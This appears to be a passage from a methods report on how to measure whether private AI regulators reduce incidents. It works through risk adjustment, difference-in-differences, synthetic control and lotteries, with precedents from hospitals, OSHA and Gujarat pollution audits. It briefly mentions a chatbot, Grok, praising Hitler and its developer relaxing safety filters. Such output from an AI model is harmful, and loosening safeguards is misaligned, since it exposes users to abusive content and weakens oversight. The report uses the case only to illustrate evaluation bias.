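*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) is the nearest equivalent to comparing Regulator A with Regulator B. It compares hospitals accredited by two rivals, the Joint Commission and DNV. Of 24 outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one such result. The tests also compared simple averages, so they cannot rule out that one accreditor did better with more difficult hospitals.

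Other evidence on accreditation looks more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a systematic review, found 15 studies with positive effects on patients' outcomes, 5 without and none with an overall negative effect. But some of the positive studies compared hospitals that complied well with an accreditor's standards to hospitals that complied badly. A well-run hospital is likely to comply better and have fewer deaths even if its accreditor contributes nothing.

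### How to calculate an expected count

Hospital statisticians use risk adjustment to allow for differences between patients, and an evaluator could use it to allow for differences between regulators' clients.

The evaluator chooses a reference group, such as all developers in the market over the same year, and calculates the group's incident rate for each type of use. These rates might be 10 recorded incidents per billion chat sessions and 200 per billion agent sessions. The evaluator then multiplies each rate by the number of sessions of that type that a regulator's clients served, and adds the results to get the expected count. Dividing the clients' recorded count by the expected count gives the observed-to-expected ratio.

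| | Chat sessions | Agent sessions | Expected incidents | Recorded incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | 1,000 million | 150 million | 10 + 30 = 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Regulator B | 1,300 million | 10 million | 13 + 2 = 15 | 18 | 1.2 |

Regulator B's clients have fewer incidents than A's and a lower rate per session, about 14 per billion against 26, because they do little of the riskier work. Their record is worse once use is taken into account. Their 18 incidents are 20% more than a typical developer would have had with the same use, while A's clients had 25% fewer than expected.

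Both ratios are uncertain because the counts are small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 for A and from 0.7 to 1.9 for B, so chance could explain the whole difference.

Each ratio compares one regulator's clients with the reference group, for that regulator's own mix of uses, so even without chance the ratios do not strictly compare A with B. Suppose both regulators' clients had the same rates, about 13 incidents per billion chat sessions and 114 per billion agent sessions. A's clients would record 30 incidents and B's would record 18, just as in the table. Both groups would have slightly higher rates than the market for chat and much lower rates for agents, and A would look better only because its clients run more agents. If there are enough incidents, the evaluator should compare the regulators separately for each type of use, or apply both sets of rates to one common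 mix.

### What belongs in the expected count

For AI, the expected count could include anything that affects the hazard and that the regulator did not choose, starting with the type of product and the amount of use. The evaluator might add the users' ages and occupations, the field of work (an agent in a hospital can do more damage than one that sorts photographs), whether customers can download the model, and how capable the model was when oversight began. These are worth including even if they are hard to obtain, because matching or adjusting only on the variables in a public database will leave much of the selection in place if developers chose their regulator based on other factors.

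Risk adjustment should leave out variables that the regulator has changed. Suppose that Regulator A persuades its clients to require human approval in half of their agent sessions, and that sessions with approval produce 50 incidents per billion instead of 200. An evaluator who treats approval as a feature of the product would lower A's expected count from 40 to 28.75. The ratio would rise from 0.75 to 1.04, and A would get no credit for its main achievement. The strength of a client's safeguards and the permissions it gives its agents raise the same problem.

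One remedy is to adjust for each client's characteristics as they were before oversight began. This works for a year or two, until the client launches new products and the old values no longer describe it. Capability is especially hard to adjust for, because a regulator may have reduced the hazard by getting a client to delay a more capable model. The evaluator would then need documents from before the regulator arrived that show what the client had planned to release.

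Some differences between clients will never be in the data. For example, nobody has a good measure of how seriously a company's managers take a warning from their engineers, though this probably affects both the incident rate and the choice of regulator. An evaluator can still work out how large such a difference would have to be to explain the gap between A and B. A's ratio of 0.75 is 0.625 times B's ratio of 1.2. If careful developers have half the incident rate of careless ones, selection alone could produce this result, provided careful developers account for 90% of expected incidents among A's clients and 24% among B's. Such a lopsided split is quite plausible in a market where developers choose freely between a strict regulator and a lenient one. An official who thinks it unlikely has some reason to credit A with part of the difference.

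### The EU code of practice

AI already has a self-selected comparison group. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, which developers of general-purpose AI models can use as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code has no private regulator, but its signatories and non-signatories are obvious groups to compare.

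If signatories have fewer incidents per session, the code may account for little of the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own frameworks for managing severe risks in 2023, well before the code existed, and would probably have continued much of that work without it. Matching companies on whether they had published a framework is not enough. Meta had one too, but its main models at the time were open-weight, so its logs were incomplete. A difference in recorded incidents between Meta and OpenAI would partly reflect how they distribute their models and how much of the use each can see.

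The AI Act also binds non-signatories, so the comparison is between signing the code and complying with the law in some other way. Signing may also change how officials treat a company. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and that it may ask other developers for more information. Similarly, in the chemical industry, Li and Khanna (2018) found in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* that members of Responsible Care received fewer planned government inspections than non-members. If extra scrutiny makes the non-signatories safer, the gap between the groups will understate what the code achieves.

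Risk adjustment could correct for some of this, such as the difference between chat and agents. It could do little about xAI, which belongs partly in each group. xAI announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter, a few weeks after Grok had praised Hitler. A company that signs just after an embarrassing failure may have signed because of it, and may have fixed its filters for the same reason.

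## Comparing changes over time and staggered starts

American workplaces became much safer during the twentieth century. In 1933, 37 of every 100,000 workers died from accidental injuries on the job, according to CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*. The rate was 18 in 1970 and 9 in 1990, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Figure 5. Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013*. A law passed by Congress in 1970 created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces. In a before-and-after comparison, OSHA would get credit for halving the death rate in twenty years.

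But the rate had already halved between 1933 and 1970, before OSHA existed. CDC lists many possible reasons for the decline, including efforts by employers and unions, safer equipment, seat belts, better treatment of the injured and a changing mix of industries. Most of these continued after 1970.

An evaluator might therefore extend the old trend and credit OSHA only with improvement beyond it. From 1933 to 1970 the death rate fell by about 1.9% a year. If it had kept falling by that percentage, it would have reached 12.2 deaths per 100,000 in 1990, about 3 more than the actual rate of 9. But the rate also fell by an average of 0.51 deaths per 100,000 a year, and if it had kept falling by that amount, it would have reached 7.7 in 1990, which is lower than the actual rate. The percentage trend is more plausible, because the fixed yearly drop would have brought deaths to zero in 2005. Even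 so, nobody knows whether either trend would have continued without OSHA.

The rate drops from 9.0 in 1990 to 4.9 in 1995, but an unknown part of that drop comes from a change of source. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics took the earlier numbers from the National Safety Council and the later ones from its own census of deaths. Sources can differ a lot. For 1980, the Council's rate was 13, while the CDC calculated 7.5 from death certificates.

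Studies of hospital accreditation show why a comparison group is useful. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that fewer heart attack and stroke patients died within 30 days of admission after their hospitals gained accreditation. The study compared the same hospitals before and after, and neither staffing nor the mix of patients had changed significantly. However, a better treatment that reached every hospital in those years would produce the same result. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a controlled design and found no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in hospital rose, perhaps because accredited hospitals began to receive sicker patients. The programmes and countries differ, so the lack of a comparison group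 may not explain why the Korean result looks better. But only the Mexican study could subtract a trend that all hospitals shared.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences is the change among a regulator's clients minus the change in a comparison group over the same period:

estimated contribution = (clients after − clients before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

Regulator A's clients went from 40 precursor events per billion sessions to 28. Suppose that developers with no regulator went from 50 to 40 over the same two years. Then

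(28 − 40) − (40 − 50) = −12 + 10 = −2.

Most of the fall of 12 also happened in the comparison group, where Regulator A had no clients. Judging by that group, Regulator A's clients would have gone from 40 to 30 without it, a figure the records alone couldn't provide, and they actually reached 28.

This calculation removes any constant difference between the groups. For example, Regulator A may have attracted careful developers, who had 10 fewer events per billion from the start. That difference is the same before and after, so it cancels out without anyone having to measure how careful the developers are. This is an advantage over matching and risk adjustment.

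The method doesn't remove differences in how the groups were changing. It assumes that without the regulator, the average rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups, which economists call parallel trends. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, emphasises that nothing guarantees parallel trends, since the people who choose a policy often know something about where the outcome is heading. A developer about to launch a risky agent could sign up with a regulator for that reason. The method also assumes that Regulator A's work doesn't affect the comparison developers.

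### Two events or four

The comparison group's rate fell by 10 events per billion, or 20% of its starting level. If Regulator A's clients would have improved by the same percentage without the regulator, their expected rate was 40 × 0.8 = 32. Their actual rate was 28, so the regulator's contribution is −4 instead of −2, a 12.5% reduction from the expected rate.

| | Before | After | Change | After ÷ before |
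|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A's clients | 40 | 28 | −12 | 0.70 |
| Comparison group | 50 | 40 | −10 | 0.80 |
| Expected for A's clients, same change in events | 40 | 30 | −10 | 0.75 |
| Expected for A's clients, same percentage change | 40 | 32 | −8 | 0.80 |

The two answers would match if both groups had started at 40. They differ because A's clients were safer to begin with, which is likely whenever developers choose their regulators. The choice between subtraction and percentages can even change whether a regulator appears to help or harm. If the comparison group had fallen to 36, subtraction would give an expected rate of 26 for A's clients and make Regulator A look harmful, while the percentage calculation would give 28.8 and make it look slightly helpful.

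Percentage changes are usually better than absolute changes for comparing incident rates. A new generation of models that fails a fifth less often removes more events from a developer with many than from one with few, and a change in logging also multiplies the rate. Comparing absolute changes can give impossible results. If a comparison group fell from 100 to 50 and A's clients started at 40, it would imply that A's clients should have reached −10. But some shocks add the same amount everywhere. For example, a flaw in a web browser that every developer's agents use might add 5 events per billion sessions to each developer's rate.

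Baker and colleagues explain that parallel trends can hold for rates and fail for their logarithms, or the reverse. Parallel trends hold on every scale only under special conditions, such as random adoption of the policy. Baker and colleagues suggest justifying the scale with a theory of how the outcome changes. An evaluator should also choose the scale before seeing the results, because if a licensing authority demanded a 10% reduction, Regulator A would pass on one scale and fail on the other, where the reduction is only 2 out of 30, or about 7%.

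The result also depends on how much weight each client gets. Baker and colleagues use the example of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which many states expanded in 2014. With every county counted equally, adult deaths rose by 0.1 per 100,000 relative to counties in states that had not expanded it. With counties weighted by population, deaths fell by 2.6 per 100,000, though that estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The first figure is an average across counties, and the second is an average across adults. Similarly, an evaluator could give each of Regulator A's clients equal weight or weight them by sessions. Weighting by sessions better reflects how many incidents the public avoids, but then one very large developer can determine the result.

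### What earlier years can show

An evaluator can run the same calculation on two years before oversight began, when the regulator's effect should be zero. Suppose Regulator A's clients went from 50 to 40 events per billion in the year before they signed up, while the comparison group went from 62.5 to 50. Both fell by 20%, which supports the percentage calculation. Subtracting one group's change from the other's would give a difference of 2.5 events per billion, even though Regulator A had not yet done anything.

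Similar trends in earlier years make parallel trends more plausible but cannot prove it, because the assumption is about what would have happened in later years without oversight. With noisy data, an evaluator may also miss a difference large enough to matter. In the Medicaid example, no single earlier year showed a statistically significant difference. But the largest jump between two of those years was about 4 deaths per 100,000, more than the estimated reduction of 2.6. If the groups' trends could have differed by that much in 2014 as well, the effect could be anywhere from 6.6 fewer deaths per 100,000 to 1.4 more. Adding sampling error widens the range to between 11.1 fewer and 5.1 more.

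The same check would be informative for Regulator A. If the gap between its clients and the comparison group had changed by up to 3 events per billion in an earlier year, the estimate of −4 would become a range from −7 to −1, before allowing for chance. Reporting that range is more useful than reporting only that the groups passed a test.

Developers may also change before oversight starts, as the Danish workplaces may have done before their audits. Suppose preparation for Regulator A reduced its clients' rate in the last year before oversight from 45 to 40. The proper starting point is then 45, the expected rate is 45 × 0.8 = 36, and the contribution is −8. Starting from 40 would give a contribution of only −4. Baker and colleagues recommend treating the announcement of a policy as its start if people respond to it. This could be hard to apply to an AI law, because companies follow a bill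 for months before anyone votes on it.

A bad year that prompts a developer to seek oversight causes the opposite error. Suppose Regulator A's clients normally had 34 events per billion, jumped to 40 because of a few unlucky releases, and then hired A to reassure customers. If they had returned to normal and shared the industry's 20% improvement, they would have reached 27.2 without the regulator, slightly better than their actual 28. The estimated reduction of 4 would come entirely from the bad year.

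Economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip. In 1978 Orley Ashenfelter found that people tended to enter job training after their earnings had temporarily fallen, so some of their later gains would have happened without the training. Using the average of several earlier years as the starting point reduces the problem, though the groups must have moved in parallel over that longer period. An evaluator can also look for comparison developers that had a similar bad year but did not hire a regulator.

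The 1969 US coal mine safety law followed an explosion in Farmington, West Virginia, that killed 78 miners the year before. According to CDC, the coal mining death rate was about 50% lower in 1971–1975 than in 1966–1970. Recovery from one unusually deadly year cannot explain much of this drop, because the 78 deaths were a small share of all deaths in the earlier period. Even without a comparison group, a sudden drop after a law that greatly expanded inspectors' powers is stronger evidence of a regulator's effect than the decline after OSHA's creation, which continued an earlier trend.

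### When developers start in different years

In staggered adoption, oversight starts on different dates for different developers, so those that start later can serve as comparisons for those that started earlier. If incidents fall in 2027 among developers that began in 2027, and in 2028 among those that began in 2028, a single industry-wide event is a less likely explanation than it would be if all the developers had started and improved in the same year.

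For years, most researchers analysed such data with a two-way fixed effects regression:

Y(i, t) = developer i's usual level + effect of year t on everyone + β × D(i, t) + error.

D is 0 until developer i comes under oversight and 1 afterwards, and researchers read β as the average effect of oversight. In 2021 Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that β is a weighted average of all the comparisons between pairs of groups with different start dates. *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time*, a guide to the software for newer methods, classes comparisons of newly overseen developers with those never or not yet overseen as good, and comparisons with developers already under oversight as bad, because those developers may still be improving as a result of it.

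In this example, the true rate without oversight is always 40 events per billion sessions. Oversight prevents 4 of those events in its first year and 12 in its second, as clients finish larger repairs.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early starters, overseen from year 2 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| Late starters, overseen from year 3 | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Never overseen | 40 | 40 | 40 |

This calculation uses only the early and late starters, in equal numbers. From year 1 to year 2, the early starters improve by 4 while the late starters stay the same, which gives the correct first-year effect of −4. From year 2 to year 3, the late starters improve by 4 but the early starters improve by 8, so using the early starters as the comparison gives −4 + 8 = +4, as if oversight had caused incidents. The regression gives the two comparisons equal weight, so β is exactly zero.

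The true average effect over the three group-years under oversight is −6.7. Adding an equal number of developers without oversight improves the regression's estimate to −4, but this still understates the effect because the regression now gives no weight to the early starters' second year.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, proposed a method that avoids the bad comparisons:

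1. Put developers that came under oversight in the same period into one group, called g after that period.
2. For each group and each later period t, calculate the change since g − 1, the last period before oversight.
3. Subtract the change over the same periods among developers not under oversight. If the groups differ in size or type of product, give more weight to comparison developers that resemble the group.
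4. Average the results using weights that the evaluator has chosen, such as each group's number of developers.

The third step gives the effect for one group in one period:

effect(g, t) = average change from g − 1 to t in group g − average change from g − 1 to t in the comparison group.

In the table, this gives −4 for the early starters in year 2, −12 for them in year 3 and −4 for the late starters in year 3. Keeping these results separate until the last step lets an official see whether a regulator's effect grows, fades or appears only among early starters, who may have volunteered because they expected to benefit most.

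The method still assumes parallel trends, and that assumption can be wrong. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied the method to US states that raised their minimum wage between 2001 and 2007 and estimated that the increases reduced teenage employment. But when they checked the trends before the increases, they found evidence that similar counties had not been moving in parallel, and they advised readers to interpret the estimates with care.

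The method also needs a comparison group of developers that are not yet under oversight. In a compulsory market, no such group remains once the last developers join. If all developers join within two years, an evaluator can compare the first group with others for at most two years, which is too short to find out whether the effect lasts. Developers that stay out of a voluntary scheme can be used for comparison for longer, but they may have stayed out because their products or attitudes to safety are different.

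Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, examined how often the older regression misleads in practice by reanalysing 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers with two newer methods. Between 12.0% and 14.9% of the estimates changed sign, but many of these were close to zero. Hull estimated a 0.7% to 2.4% probability that the older regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign. The newer methods were less precise, with standard errors 9% to 40% larger on average.

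Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same test to 40 business papers and found more disagreement, with 18.0% to 25.1% of estimates changing sign. Disagreement was more common where every unit eventually received the treatment. This would also happen in a compulsory market in oversight, so its evaluators have more reason than most to use the newer methods, though they will need more data for the same precision.

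### Inspections that arrived at different times

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US watchdog set up after the Enron scandal, inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Many of these firms are foreign. Some governments, including China's, refused for years to let the board's inspectors in, while others admitted them at different times.

Phillip Lamoreaux used this variation in a 2016 study in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*. Auditors exposed to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. In a 2020 study in *The Accounting Review*, Nemit Shroff found that companies raised more outside finance and invested more after the board inspected their auditors.

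The auditors did not choose whether their governments would admit inspectors, so selection is less of a worry here than with voluntary certification. It is still a concern because countries that blocked inspectors differ from those that let them in, and their companies might have followed different trends anyway. The board resembles the licensing authority in an AI regulatory market more than Regulator A, because it supervises private firms that check other companies. The studies suggest that such supervision can change how carefully those firms work.

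Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena studied a much shorter change in a 2017 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, inspects hospitals without warning. The researchers compared patients admitted during an inspection week with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. About 7.0% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, against 7.2% in the other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). At major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points.

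A hospital can't choose the date of a surprise inspection, and little else about it changes within a few weeks, so comparing inspection weeks with ordinary weeks gives fairly good evidence that patients do better while inspectors are present. The comparison does not measure the overall effect of accreditation, because the hospitals are accredited in the ordinary weeks too. If staff keep up their better habits after the inspectors leave, the later weeks also improve, and the difference understates the effect of the visit.

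An evaluator could do the same with surprise inspections of AI developers, counting precursor events in the weeks around each visit. The effect would probably differ, because doctors and nurses can pay more attention at once, while an inspection does not change how a deployed model behaves. The counts would likely reflect only things that staff can change within days, such as how quickly they respond to alerts.

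### One overseen developer

Regulator A may have only one client large enough to matter, and there may be no other developer on a similar path. In that case, the evaluator can use synthetic control, which compares the client with a weighted mixture of other developers. They choose the weights so that the mixture tracks the client as closely as possible before oversight, then follow both afterwards.

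| Events per billion sessions | Three years before | Two years before | One year before | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A's client | 52 | 46 | 40 | 28 |
| Developer P | 64 | 56 | 50 | 40 |
| Developer Q | 40 | 36 | 30 | 22 |
| Half P, half Q | 52 | 46 | 40 | 31 |

An equal mixture of P and Q matches the client in all three earlier years, although neither resembles it alone. The mixture then falls to 31 while the client falls to 28, so the estimated contribution is −3.

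In 2010, Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller published a study of California's tobacco control programme, which began after voters approved a cigarette tax in 1988. They built a synthetic California from a mixture of other states, mainly Utah, Nevada, Montana and Colorado. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic one. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the analysis for each of the 38 comparison states as if it had adopted the programme. California's gap was the largest relative to how closely each synthetic state had matched the real one before the programme. If all 39 states had been equally likely to rank first on this measure, the probability that California would do so was 1 in 39, or about 2.6%.

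This works less well for AI developers. With only six comparison developers, even the most extreme result has a 1 in 7 probability of arising by chance. The California study also had almost two decades of earlier sales to match, whereas a match over three years of incident rates could easily be a coincidence. Monthly data would give more points but also more noise. If the client has the most capable model and the highest incident rate in the industry, no mixture of other developers can reproduce its rate. With so few developers in the mixture, trouble at one of them can also distort the result. If Q had relaxed its safety filters that year, as xAI did with Grok, the synthetic rate would have jumped and Regulator A would have looked more effective than it was.

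### One model served in every state

Researchers often use US states for staggered comparisons because states often adopt laws at different times. During the 1990s, 14 states had laws that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. The laws let each factory choose its own methods and targets, much as a private regulator might ask a developer for a safety plan. In a 2007 study of about 31,000 manufacturing plants, Lori Bennear found that the laws reduced toxic releases by around 30%, though the effect seemed to fade after about six years. The plants reported their own releases, so some of the reduction could reflect changes in reporting.

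Bennear could compare states because a factory in New Jersey is subject to New Jersey's law and does most of its polluting there. But if a Californian law leads a developer to repair a fault in a general-purpose AI model, the developer will usually release the repaired model in Texas as well. Suppose the law reduces the model's rate from 40 to 28 in both states. A difference-in-differences comparison of California with Texas would then put the law's contribution at zero, even though the law caused the whole fall.

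Adding more states does not help, because fifty states using the same model provide fifty records of its behaviour but only one decision by the developer about whether to repair it. If a second state adopts a similar law a year later, the developer may already comply and have nothing left to change. Comparing states can detect only effects limited to particular states, such as a feature the developer switches off for accounts in one state.

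The units must be able to come under oversight separately. Developers are the obvious choice, since each has its own engineers and starting date, but there are few of them. Another option is to use a single developer's products. Regulator A might start overseeing a client's coding agent in January and its customer service agent in July, using the second as a comparison until then. That comparison would miss any benefit that reaches both products, for example if engineers use what they learned from the first to fix the second.

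Companies that deploy AI may be the most promising units to compare, because there are far more of them than developers. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same model to draft medical notes and come under Regulator A's oversight in groups over two years. The shared model, which ruins a comparison between states, helps here because any improvement to it reaches all the hospitals at once. Subtracting the change at hospitals not yet under oversight therefore removes the improvement's effect and leaves the effect of oversight on how hospitals use the model, such as which notes a doctor must check. The effect of a state law on deployers could be estimated the same way, provided the law changes what deployers do locally and not the model itself.

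Researchers have already used small units to study an AI product. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applied Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, among others, to open-source software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times. Adoption sped up development in the short term but made the code more complex in the long term, an effect that a study of only the first few months would have missed.

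The same design could test a safeguard that a regulator requires, if a developer switches it on for some business customers before others. With thousands of customers, the estimate of the safeguard's effect might be fairly precise. But it would cover only that safeguard, and crediting the effect to Regulator A would still require evidence that the developer would not have introduced the safeguard anyway.

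## Randomly assigning developers to regulators

Even a comparison of changes can make a programme that does nothing look effective. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs recognise safe workplaces, and only those with injury rates below their industry's average can join. Levine (2012) gave an example in testimony to a congressional committee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. In it, 100 imaginary firms with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods in the hope of joining, but the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by luck, and only those get in. Difference-in-differences would show that members had improved more than other firms over the two years, so the programme would appear to have reduced injuries.

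Suppose OSHA had instead randomly chosen 50 of the 100 firms at the start to follow the methods. Both halves would then have about the same number of lucky firms, and comparing them would correctly show little or no effect.

### What drawing lots balances

In the earlier comparison of A's clients with B's, 28 − 50 = (28 − x) + (x − 50), the second bracket was selection, and x was the unknown rate that A's clients would have had under B. If officials divide one pool of developers between A and B by lot, B's clients are a random sample of the same pool as A's. Their rate of 50 is then an estimate of x, and the second bracket is zero on average. In symbols,

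average Y of those drawn for A − average Y of those drawn for B ≈ average of Y(A) − Y(B) over the whole pool.

Random assignment also accounts for industry trends. Both groups face the same new models and scares in the same year, so anything that changes incidents across the industry affects both averages. The evaluator doesn't need to assume parallel trends, because developers that were about to improve, or that have traits nobody can measure, are as likely to land in one group as in the other. Since the groups also start at the same level on average, it matters little whether the evaluator compares changes in the number of incidents or percentage changes.

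Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but any single assignment can still leave them different by chance. In an Indian experiment with several hundred factories, 34% of the comparison plants had a bag filter, which removes dust from exhaust, against 24% of the plants in the other group. The researchers had checked 20 characteristics, so chance alone would produce about one gap of that size. With only a handful of AI developers, a chance difference between the groups could be larger than the regulator's contribution.

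Random assignment does not remove the detection effect either. If Regulator A makes its clients log more, the comparison will show that A raised recorded incidents, even if the assignment was perfectly random.

### Whether, when or by which regulator

Officials can draw lots for different things, and each kind of draw answers a different question.

| What officials draw lots for | Who is compared | What the difference estimates |
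|---|---|---|
| Whether a developer comes under oversight | Overseen and not overseen | This regulator against none |
| When oversight starts | Started and still waiting | Oversight so far against none yet |
| Which regulator | A's clients and B's clients | A against B |
| Scarce places with a regulator | Winners and losers among applicants | The effect on developers that apply |

Some developers can be left without oversight in a voluntary scheme or a pilot, but not where the law requires everyone to have a regulator. In that case, officials can bring every developer under oversight but randomly assign the starting dates, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge design. Suppose 120 companies that deploy AI agents must all join Regulator A, which can take on 30 each quarter, and officials draw lots for the order. The evaluator compares 30 overseen companies with 90 waiting companies in the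 first quarter, 60 with 60 in the second, and 90 with 30 in the third. Each comparison has to stay within one quarter. Each company's overseen quarters come after its waiting quarters, so pooling the quarters would attribute any general improvement over time to A.

As with any staggered adoption, the comparison ends once no companies are still waiting for their regulator, which happens here after the third quarter. Waiting companies would distort the comparison if they prepared early, and those that know their start date may also put off repairs until the regulator arrives.

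In a compulsory market that every developer has already joined, the remaining option is to assign developers to regulators by lottery. The odds need not be equal. A large regulator could receive twice as many developers as a small one, as long as the evaluator knows each developer's odds of being assigned to each regulator and adjusts for them.

A lottery is easiest to introduce when a regulator has too few places, because it has to turn some developers away anyway. If 100 developers apply for 40 places, the winners and losers will, on average, have been equally keen to join. However, the result applies only to developers that would apply, and if the losers hire another regulator, the lottery no longer compares oversight with no oversight.

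### Auditors drawn by lot in Gujarat

The closest precedent for assigning private overseers at random comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. Many of them hire and pay a private firm, which measures their pollution on three visits and reports to the state's pollution control board. Dishonest auditors can lose their certificates. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking the measurements properly would cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

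Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By lot, 233 plants entered a reformed system and 240 stayed in the old one. The reform had several parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
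- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit depending on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform made such false reports about 80% less likely.

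Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when auditing a plant in the reformed system. The change therefore did not come from better auditors taking the better-paid work.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues had pollution measured independently at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41, so the reduction could be tiny or substantial. Most of it was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The board had threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against readings less than 50% above it. The share of readings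 within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour where the government was likely to act on them, and an honest private AI regulator would probably depend on the same backing.

An evaluator who relied on the auditors' figures would have reached the opposite conclusion. Reported pollution was 0.10 standard deviations higher in the reformed group because auditors had stopped hiding it, even though actual pollution had fallen. The detection effect appears here too, although selection was not a problem in this experiment.

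Assignment, payment and checking changed together, so the effect of assignment alone is unknown. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work without the others. Auditors paid from a central pool still have a reason to be lenient if plants choose them, and even assigned auditors can take bribes if nobody checks their work. Accuracy pay may have mattered by itself, since reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But it began for all those plants at the same time, so this evidence comes from a comparison over time, not from the randomization.

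The result compares two systems for running the same audits, so it doesn't estimate the effect of auditing versus no auditing, or of one audit firm versus another. Because each plant in the reformed group was randomly assigned an auditor, the experiment could in principle have ranked the firms too. But in the first year 18 firms shared that group's 163 audits, and about nine plants per firm is too few to tell most firms apart.

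A larger case comes from Italy, where mayors controlled the choice of the accountants who audit their towns' budgets until a 2011 law handed it to a computerised draw. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied 5,603 municipalities and found that their net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9% once a randomly drawn auditor arrived. The rules on auditors' pay and duties stayed the same. But the law also ended reappointment, and 57% of auditors had previously been reappointed. Almost 14,000 new auditors also joined the list. The draw decided which auditor a town got, but the date a town entered the system depended on when its previous auditor's term ran out, so the estimates come from difference-in-differences rather than an experiment.

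### Inspections chosen at random

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The paper's confidence intervals fit these estimates only if the intervals are in logarithms, in which case they convert to reductions of about 2% to 16% in injuries and 8% to 40% in costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, and there was no sign of damage to employment, sales or firms' survival.

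Levine and colleagues counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for inspectors. Inspectors often order employers to keep fuller logs, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even if no more workers are hurt. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

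The workplaces that were not inspected still had to follow the same safety rules and could still have been inspected. The 9.4% therefore measures the effect of an inspection rather than the effect of the agency as a whole. Levine told Congress that the method does not capture any effect the threat of inspection has on other workplaces.

More inspections do not always improve compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, on inspections by the pollution board itself. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such experiments, the experiment randomly assigned 481 plants to receive extra inspections and 479 to a comparison group. This more than doubled the number of inspections but raised compliance only slightly.

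Duflo and colleagues think the added inspections went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. The experiment assigned the added inspections at random, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators on those visits. Using a model fitted to the data, the researchers estimated that inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

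To measure Regulator A's contribution, officials should assign developers to A at random but let A choose which of their systems to inspect. If officials also chose those systems at random, they would make A less effective and so measure a worse regulator than the one they licensed.

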